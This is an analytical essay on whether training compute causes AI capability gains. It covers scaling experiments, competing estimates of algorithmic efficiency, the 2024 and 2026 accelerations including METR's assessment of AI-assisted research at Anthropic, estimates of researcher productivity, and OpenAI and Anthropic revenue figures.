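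## Does compute cause capability, or only rise with it?

Giving every new model the same sample of real work would show how fast AI is improving, but not why. The usual evidence that compute causes the improvement is a chart on logarithmic axes, where capability rises in a straight line with compute. Almost anything else that grew exponentially over the same years would produce an equally straight line if it were plotted in place of compute.

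Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, research staff doubles every year, and time horizons grow 3.6-fold, which is their long-run rate. Relative to the first year:

| Year | Training compute | Research staff | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 91 | 8 | 47 |
| 4 | 410 | 16 | 168 |

Raising compute to the power 0.85 reproduces the last column, as does raising staff to the power 1.85 or using a formula based only on the date. Any mixture of the three fits just as well, and more years of the same growth would not help to choose between them. In real data, one formula will always fit slightly better than the others, but the difference may be due to noise.

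The formulas give different predictions only when the inputs stop growing together. If compute stays at 410 in year 5 while staff doubles again, the compute formula predicts that the horizon stays at 168, the staff formula predicts 605, and an equal mixture of the two predicts about 320. Statisticians call the difficulty of separating causes that grow together an identification problem. Solving it requires cases in which compute changed and the other possible causes did not, or the reverse.

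### Experiments that vary compute on purpose

The cleanest tests of whether compute causes capability come from the experiments behind scaling laws. Researchers train a series of models with the same methods and data, and choose how much compute each one gets. The date and the size of the staff are the same for every run, so they cannot explain differences in capability between the models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained such a series of small language models. They subtracted the part of the prediction error that scaling cannot remove and found that the rest fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093, so ten times as much compute removed about 19% of it. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found a steeper exponent, −0.154, which implies a reduction of about 30%, but it used different data and split text into tokens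 differently. More compute causes lower prediction error, by an amount that depends on other training choices.

Prediction error is an average over all the tokens in a text, and few of them show whether a model can solve a problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, therefore tested their models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks. They trained models at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which gave them a curve of task performance against compute for each training recipe. The causal evidence therefore extends to simple tasks.

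At the largest compute budget, models trained with the GPT-NeoX recipe had lower prediction error on a collection of educational web pages than models trained with the older GPT-2 recipe, but did worse on the benchmark tasks. Noise in the benchmark scores may be the reason. A more serious limitation is that even the largest of these runs used less than a millionth of the compute of a frontier model, so they are little evidence of what another tenfold increase would achieve at the frontier.

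### Models with the same methods or the same compute

Ho and colleagues compared models within Meta's Llama families to isolate the effect of compute, which is the closest thing to a full-size experiment. On their capability scale, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 points on average, from 0.28 for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for Llama 2. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about as much capability as eight months of progress.

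Converted to the ECI, the average is roughly 9 to 11 points. Cunningham and colleagues get about 15 points from a regression across the models in Epoch AI's data. The identification problem would produce a difference in this direction. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so comparing models of different dates overstates the effect of compute by including some of the improvement that came from methods. With the smaller slope, the productivity gain needed for a self-sustaining feedback loop in AI research rises from 15% per ECI point to between 20% and 25%.

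Another test is to compare models trained with similar compute in different years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Compute therefore cannot be the only cause of progress.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 provide similar evidence at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after scaling up pretraining, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says it disappointed many people. GPT-5 followed six months later and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though both figures are outsiders' estimates. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months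 of gains came from RL and other training after pretraining.

The table uses capability scores from Ho and colleagues. The last column converts each gain into the increase in pretraining compute that would produce it, using the average slope of the Llama families.

| Model | Capability | Gain over GPT-4o | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | | |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.32 | 7× |
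| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 | 0.51 | 21× |
| o3 (high setting) | 2.51 | 0.74 | 82× |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 0.88 | 190× |

GPT-4.5 was a real improvement on GPT-4o, so scaling up pretraining still worked. But matching GPT-5 by pretraining alone would have taken about 28 times the compute of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by compute would put their capabilities in the wrong order.

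Other kinds of compute may explain part of the gap. GPT-5 reasons at length before answering, while GPT-4.5 does not. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models has the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but requires much more compute at inference. OpenAI also uses most of its research compute for experiments, which may have produced the better methods. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a model's capability follows its own training compute, but not against the broader claim that capability follows a company's total compute. The broader claim is harder to test because total compute, staff and spending have all grown over time.

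### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

To work out how much compute contributed to AI progress, we need to estimate how much came from better methods and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most common figure, a gain in compute efficiency of about threefold a year. The paper fits a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by prediction error. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 over that period.

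Their method assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good techniques at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's article on software progress. The fit overstates the effect of compute if developers with better techniques also train larger models, and understates it if developers with poor techniques use extra compute to make up for them. Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting bias could be large in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

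The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues uses benchmark scores instead of prediction error, and avoids part of this problem by estimating the effect of compute from the Llama families. Its central estimate of sixfold a year applies to the most capable models at each date. The estimate is ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, for the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. Ho and colleagues trust the high estimate from Llama 3.1 less than the others, but found no good reason to exclude it.

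MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher figure. It takes a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell between 2023 and 2025. Across the different scores tested, the median rate was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was about 60-fold.

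A critic objected that this result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models that matched them with better methods would appear to show huge efficiency gains. When the analyst reran the calculation without the two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew this objection.

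Another weakness is that the rate for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some lines had only two or three models. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks, and many reason at length, which replaces some training compute with inference. The critic and the analyst reached fairly similar estimates. The critic's forecast for the following year implied about a 13-fold fall in the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model, while the analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

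MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures how little compute developers need to catch up with an existing model. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a new model can learn from an older one's outputs, which is called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which is why Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. A compute-extrapolation model also needs the rate of progress at the frontier, because it is used to predict what the next large training run will achieve.

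Several published estimates fall between threefold and fourfold a year, but they don't confirm one another because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that two of them concern training and a third concerns the cost of running models. It attributes the third mostly to distillation.

Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training, including the RL stage, for which developers publish very little data. He adds that the number might change from one day to the next.

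### Where the efficiency gains come from

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such a gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs. The main alternative explanations are better data and larger training runs.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most algorithmic progress to better data. Developers used to train on poorly filtered web pages, and now choose or generate text that teaches the skills they want. Some of the gain comes from dropping skills that nobody tests. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the much newer Qwen3, but no benchmark tests that knowledge.

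Patel and Han measured the separate contributions of training recipes and data by combining recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate effects would give a 44-fold reduction, so combining the published benefits of individual improvements can exaggerate progress.

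They think data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also warn against dismissing the recipes. Much research on model design makes large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and small experiments cannot measure that benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by adding and removing well-known improvements in small models. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with published estimates for data and other changes they did not test, the total gain was below 100-fold.

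Another experiment compared two model designs, LSTMs and Transformers, at different sizes. LSTMs, the older design, process text one token at a time, while Transformers, introduced in 2017, process many tokens at once during training. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

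The researchers extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, switching to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with compute. Improvements that work equally well at every budget add only a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two gains that grow with compute account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

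Measured efficiency can keep rising even when nobody discovers anything. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stay at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary Transformer. Whether the same models show exponential algorithmic progress or none therefore depends on the baseline.

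The 88% figure is less certain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap, and few people have looked for them. The 2024 study found almost no change over time in the benefit of scale, but it tested for a gradual shift, and such a test may not detect the effect of a single design change.

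Cunningham and colleagues consider it proven that past algorithmic progress favoured large runs, while Ho finds the evidence suggestive but not decisive. Ho also notes in his February 2026 article that capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. Methods that need ever larger runs cannot easily explain that, so he thinks better data is the more likely cause. The experiments show that some methods work better at larger scale, but the size of this effect at the frontier is uncertain.

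### When effective compute explains capability by definition

Most of these efficiency estimates are residuals, which measure the improvement that compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare them to economists' measure of productivity, the part of economic growth that capital and labour do not explain. In the simplest version, capability C equals efficiency A times training compute T. Researchers observe C and T, and calculate A as C/T. Multiplying A by T to get effective compute therefore gives C again.

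No pair of models could contradict a theory that calculates effective compute from capability. Suppose a new model is as capable as last year's methods would have been with 30 times the compute. Its effective compute is then 30 times higher. Efficiency must have risen sixfold if the developer used five times as much compute as last year, or 60-fold if it used half as much. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 has about 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5, however much compute OpenAI used to train it.

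The sixfold estimate has this problem when it is used to explain the same models. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, Ho and colleagues' equation attributes 0.25 points of capability a year to compute and 0.30 to better methods. These add up to exactly the 0.55 points they observed because they defined the contribution of better methods as whatever compute didn't explain.

A fairer test uses the threefold efficiency estimate, which comes from prediction error in models up to 2023 and so does not depend on recent benchmark scores. Combined with the same compute growth and the average Llama slope, it predicts a gain of 0.44 points a year. The observed rate is 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so the prediction is somewhat low. The slopes of individual Llama families give predictions from 0.31 to 0.52. Effective compute roughly predicts the observed rate, but the prediction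 is too imprecise to rule out other explanations.

Some evidence avoids the circularity. The comparisons within Llama families need no efficiency estimate, and the capability scores do not use compute data. Gundlach and colleagues, and Patel and Han, measured efficiency by training old and new versions side by side, though only in small models. The threefold, sixfold and MIRI estimates were inferred from performance, so they cannot show that effective compute explains the performance of the models they came from. They can still help to forecast future models if the forecaster fixes the rate in advance.

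### Compute's share of the gain

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and its gains multiply with those from efficiency, as effective compute assumes, each efficiency estimate implies a share of progress that comes from compute. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, so the contributions of compute and efficiency add up to the total.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Compute's share of the growth in effective compute |
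|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 77% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 67% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 58% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 46% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 40% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 35% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 27% |

With the 2025 study's full range of 1 to 50, compute's share could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. Summarizing the 2024 study, Ho concludes that algorithms had mattered less than compute over the previous decade, which fits the upper rows but not the lower ones. The estimates cover different years, so the true rate may also have changed.

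The shares also indicate that if training compute stopped growing, the direct effect would be to slow progress by between about a quarter and three quarters. The total effect would be larger if efficiency gains depend on larger runs, or if experiment compute stopped growing too. If efficiency gains do depend on larger runs, a single percentage for compute is also misleading. For example, a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM in a large run requires both the design and the compute, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them.

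Compute does cause capability. In controlled experiments and within model families, using more compute with the same methods produces better models. But better methods and data also improve models without additional compute, and the evidence does not establish whether they have contributed more than compute has. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, and suggest measuring efficiency at several scales. Both steps would narrow the range of estimates for how much of the progress came from compute and how much from methods and data.

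## Did progress speed up, and was compute the reason?

When compute and capability both grow steadily, their trends cannot show which one drives the other. A change of pace is more informative, because if capability speeds up while compute keeps growing at its old rate, something else must have changed. Researchers have identified two possible changes of pace, one across the frontier in 2024 and one at Anthropic from October 2025.

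### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, which means no acceleration. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a third was a line that could bend at one date. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Flexible curves nearly always match past data well, so Epoch AI judged all eight by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024, predicted the following six months and measured the error. It then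 added the next observation and repeated this.

| Measure | First forecasts use data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| METR 50% time horizon | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | No acceleration |

The pair of lines gave the best forecasts across the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion also held when Epoch AI counted only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

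On each measure, several of the upward curves did about as well as the pair of lines, so the data do not determine the current growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts because the pair of lines implies that AI is now progressing at a faster but steady pace, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it is still accelerating. Seven of the eight curves could not level off, so the test also provides little evidence about whether the faster pace is fading.

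Epoch AI suggests that scores on WeirdML V2 improved steadily because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at the benchmark's restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work without checkable answers.

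Epoch AI's curves use release dates, not compute, so they cannot identify what caused the 2024 break. Within a few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning, trained models to reason at length and used more compute on each answer. Training compute doesn't seem to have jumped. OpenAI reportedly built its first reasoning models on a base model it already had, and reinforcement learning was still a small part of total training compute. So the break probably came from a new way of using compute, not faster growth in training compute. In a compute-extrapolation model, the break would appear as a rise in algorithmic efficiency.

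### The debate over Mythos Preview

The question of whether progress had sped up arose again in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's own index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

Outside analysts estimated that Mythos would score about 161 on the public ECI. GPT-5 had scored 150 eight months earlier, so the frontier had risen at about 16 points a year, close to its usual pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's contained more coding and agent tasks. A commenter said that the estimate of 161 was converted from Anthropic's scores to put Mythos on the same scale as models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the results differ mainly because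 they compare Mythos with different models. It was a large jump from Anthropic's earlier models but roughly on trend for the industry.

Todd considered several explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind its rivals. Anthropic might have used an unusually large training run, producing early gains that it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. Models might also have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that carry over to much longer tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress.

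He thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, catching up or a large training run. If AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, as some outside experts estimated, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute.

Todd also suggested watching Mythos's 80% time horizon, which he expected to be about six hours. Naam later put it at about four hours, compared with one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Two doublings in two months is much faster than the trend, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

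Todd also used the price of computing as an indicator. If algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip can do more valuable work and should cost more to rent. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before his review. Better algorithms could explain the rise, but so could a surge in customers for existing coding agents.

### METR's study of Anthropic

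METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better data than Todd. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, its researchers saw scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, efficiency gains and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

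METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it reflects METR's overall uncertainty about the pace of progress, not only the uncertainty in the fitted trend.

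METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had previously published. Infobae reports that it is higher because METR included newer models. According to the Indian Express, these were three unreleased internal models that finished training between July and October.

METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, so AI's contribution seems to have grown since then.

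The finding about compute covers only training compute, which excludes the compute used for most experiments and by Anthropic's AI agents as they help with research. Either could have grown faster while training compute kept growing at the same rate. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

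Before the study, METR's researchers thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Most of those who worked on the study changed their minds, though some disagreement remained.

The public cannot check their reasoning in full. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Their agreement allowed METR to publish its main conclusions freely, to disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on that information. But METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should.

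ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make the work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

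METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, and models may have improved more at these than at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further shortly before the study ended, and the AECI had sometimes understated what new models could do in practice.

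### Was Anthropic catching up?

The public ECI frontier has risen steadily since September 2024, so it shows no second acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread of short posts, explains how this can be true even if Anthropic has sped up.

The frontier tracks only the best score any company has reached, so it can miss changes at companies that are behind. According to nostalgebraist, the break in 2024 was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals and set the frontier for some time. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it accelerated by a similar factor of about two, and its models eventually took the lead. On this account, there was one acceleration at each company rather than two across the industry.

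The break at Anthropic is visible in public scores, so it does not depend on the AECI or on unreleased models. Its cause is less clear. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. AI agents were too weak to help much in 2024, so nobody credited them with OpenAI's acceleration that year. They need not have caused the similar acceleration at Anthropic a year later either.

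This is a serious challenge to METR's attribution, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. But METR was explaining the pace in October 2026, a year after the break. Anthropic could have sped up because it expanded reinforcement learning, then kept up the faster pace because AI was helping its researchers. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning that outsiders have not.

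If Anthropic was only catching up, its new pace should stay constant or slow down as reinforcement learning becomes expensive. If AI is speeding up research more and more, Anthropic's pace should rise again, and OpenAI should have a second acceleration of its own. OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the public frontier, which favours the catch-up explanation.

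### A newer break at OpenAI

New data from OpenAI suggest the opposite. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the log-perplexity of 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the prediction error that scaling laws describe. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the base models before any reinforcement learning, so a late expansion of reinforcement learning cannot directly explain the change. If the change is real, OpenAI has sped up in a second way.

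Faster growth in compute might explain part of the speedup. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the error by the same amount, and compute is the only cause. If pretraining compute grew 4.5-fold a year before the break, it would have to grow more than 40,000-fold a year after it, which is impossible. But OpenAI reportedly used the same base model for several releases in 2024 and 2025, so its pretraining compute may have grown slowly in that period. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, the required rate after the break would be about 18-fold a year. A company could reach that rate for a short time by moving to a much larger base model after a long pause.

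OpenAI's sample also consists of code. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, error on this sample would fall faster than error on ordinary text. The faster trend covers only a few models over less than a year, so it is too early to treat it as a lasting change.

### How much more productive are the researchers?

METR's 80% estimate depends on AI having made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported in October that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

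There are other reasons to doubt self-reported gains. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that its own staff, who knew about such errors, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

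Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when writing or thinking. He considers this very unlikely for Mythos Preview.

Thomas Kwa of METR used code output instead of self-reports. He calculated that the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code by the second quarter of 2026 would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding.

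That result could depend on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. M is again the increase in code output and U the increase in the researcher's total output. Let g be the increase in code written per hour of coding and σ the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If researchers divide their time sensibly, then

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

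With M fixed at 8, each value of σ gives a different picture of how researchers work, but almost the same gain in output:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up g | Share of time now spent coding | Total output U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must make coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it and need a smaller speed-up. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase. The calculation also rules out that every project needs a fixed amount of code, because code output could then at most double.

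Kwa's result is less certain than it appears in the table, because more lines of code may not mean more useful code. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and for AI probably helping least with the most important code, lowers the gain to about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

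### Can that explain a doubling?

When a company's researchers become 2.5 times as productive, its progress speeds up by less than 2.5 times. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which research speeds up by the increase in labour productivity raised to the power 0.55, with compute accounting for the rest. By this formula, a 2.5-fold productivity gain makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Research improves algorithms, but capability also depends on training compute, and METR found no acceleration in training compute.

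The table combines these steps, on the assumption that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. It shows how much faster capability would grow if algorithmic efficiency had been growing threefold or tenfold a year without AI's help.

| Researchers' productivity | Source | Speed of research | Capability growth (3× efficiency) | Capability growth (10× efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview | 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
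| 2.5× | Kwa, central estimate | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| 4× | Staff survey, Mythos Preview | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 6× | Staff polls, Mythos 5 | 2.7× | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| 12× | Staff polls, October 2026 | 3.9× | 2.2× | 2.8× |

If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it would have to raise capability growth about 1.7-fold. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be four to six times as productive as without AI. That is well above Kwa's estimate for the second quarter but well below what staff reported in October, after Anthropic had developed stronger models. METR's attribution is therefore possible, but it requires either a large increase in productivity after the second quarter or a larger effect of labour on research than the formula allows.

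In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's code output per person was only 2.5 times its earlier level. By Kwa's simplest method, this means researchers were about 1.6 times as productive and capability grew at most 1.2 times as fast. AI help therefore cannot explain a doubling of the pace in late 2025, so reinforcement learning or another change must have started the acceleration.

### What the accelerations mean for each model

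A model in which capability depends only on training compute cannot explain why capability grew faster at Anthropic, because training compute did not grow faster. The same objection applies to the 2024 break, though less strongly, because the compute figures are outsiders' estimates.

A compute-extrapolation model that includes efficiency can still fit, but efficiency has to grow much faster. Suppose that Anthropic's effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year before October 2025, 4.5-fold from training compute and threefold from efficiency, and that a given increase in effective compute still adds the same number of points. The growth in efficiency then has to rise as follows:

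| Capability growth compared with before | Required growth in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1.3× (low end of METR's judgement) | about 7× a year |
| 1.5× (low end of the AECI interval) | 11× a year |
| 1.9× (central estimate) | 31× a year |
| 2.8× (high end of the AECI interval) | about 325× a year |

A rate of 7 or 11 would be unremarkable, since some estimates for the whole industry are already that high, but a rate of 31 would be extraordinary if Anthropic sustained it. With a range this wide, the fit means little if forecasters calculate the efficiency rate after the fact.

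In Whitfill and colleagues' version, experiment compute drives efficiency. To raise efficiency growth to 31-fold a year, experiment compute would have to grow about 37-fold a year. No company could keep this up for long, because the world's stock of chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year. At the low end of METR's range, experiment compute would need to grow about sevenfold a year, which a company could manage for a while by moving chips from other uses. This version would therefore hold only if the acceleration is small or temporary.

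The calendar view fits the industry better than it fits a single company. Its trend broke in 2024, but the public frontier has stayed close to a straight line since then, even as the leading company changed. If Anthropic now leads and keeps its faster pace, the public trend should steepen in 2027. The view that gains will level off did not predict either acceleration, although a late expansion of reinforcement learning at Anthropic would fit its claim that the recent gains came from a method that developers can scale up cheaply only once. These results mostly don't affect the view that adoption and real work set the pace, since the AECI and METR's judgement both concern well-specified tasks.

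Research feedback fits METR's interpretation best, but a doubling of the pace does not show that the feedback sustains itself. In steady growth, if λ/β is 1, feedback of strength f multiplies the growth of capability by 1/(1 − f). If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, f is about 0.42. Even if it caused all of a 2.8-fold acceleration, f would be about 0.64, still below the self-sustaining threshold of 1. These estimates assume that growth has settled at its new rate, and if Anthropic's pace is still rising, the feedback is stronger than these estimates.

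## Does revenue follow compute and capability?

Compute-extrapolation models that forecast revenue assume that compute raises capability and that capability raises revenue. Anthropic's results for 2026 put the second assumption in doubt. METR judged in October that Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, but the company's revenue growth had slowed sharply over the summer.

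### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering, which gave outsiders proper accounts to work with. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the figures for the later quarters come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which covers the amended prospectus of 2 November. The annual figures are the most reliable because US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts. The quarterly figures are unaudited. OpenAI's quarterly revenue is an estimate from Sacra, a private research firm.

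| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | |

Anthropic's first-quarter figure is its half-year total minus the second quarter.

Run rates give a longer series for OpenAI and more recent figures for Anthropic. OpenAI's finance chief published three OpenAI run rates in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Anthropic's run rates up to May come from its own announcements, which Willison (2026) collected on his blog. Its last two come from company disclosures before the share sale, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

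| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | | Company statement |
| 2024 | $6 billion | | Company statement |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion | Company statements |
| February 2026 | | $14 billion | Company statement |
| April 2026 | | over $30 billion | Company statement |
| May 2026 | | over $47 billion | Company statement |
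| July 2026 | $40 billion | | Private estimate |
| 30 September 2026 | | about $71 billion | Share-sale disclosure |
| 31 October 2026 | | about $81 billion | Share-sale disclosure |

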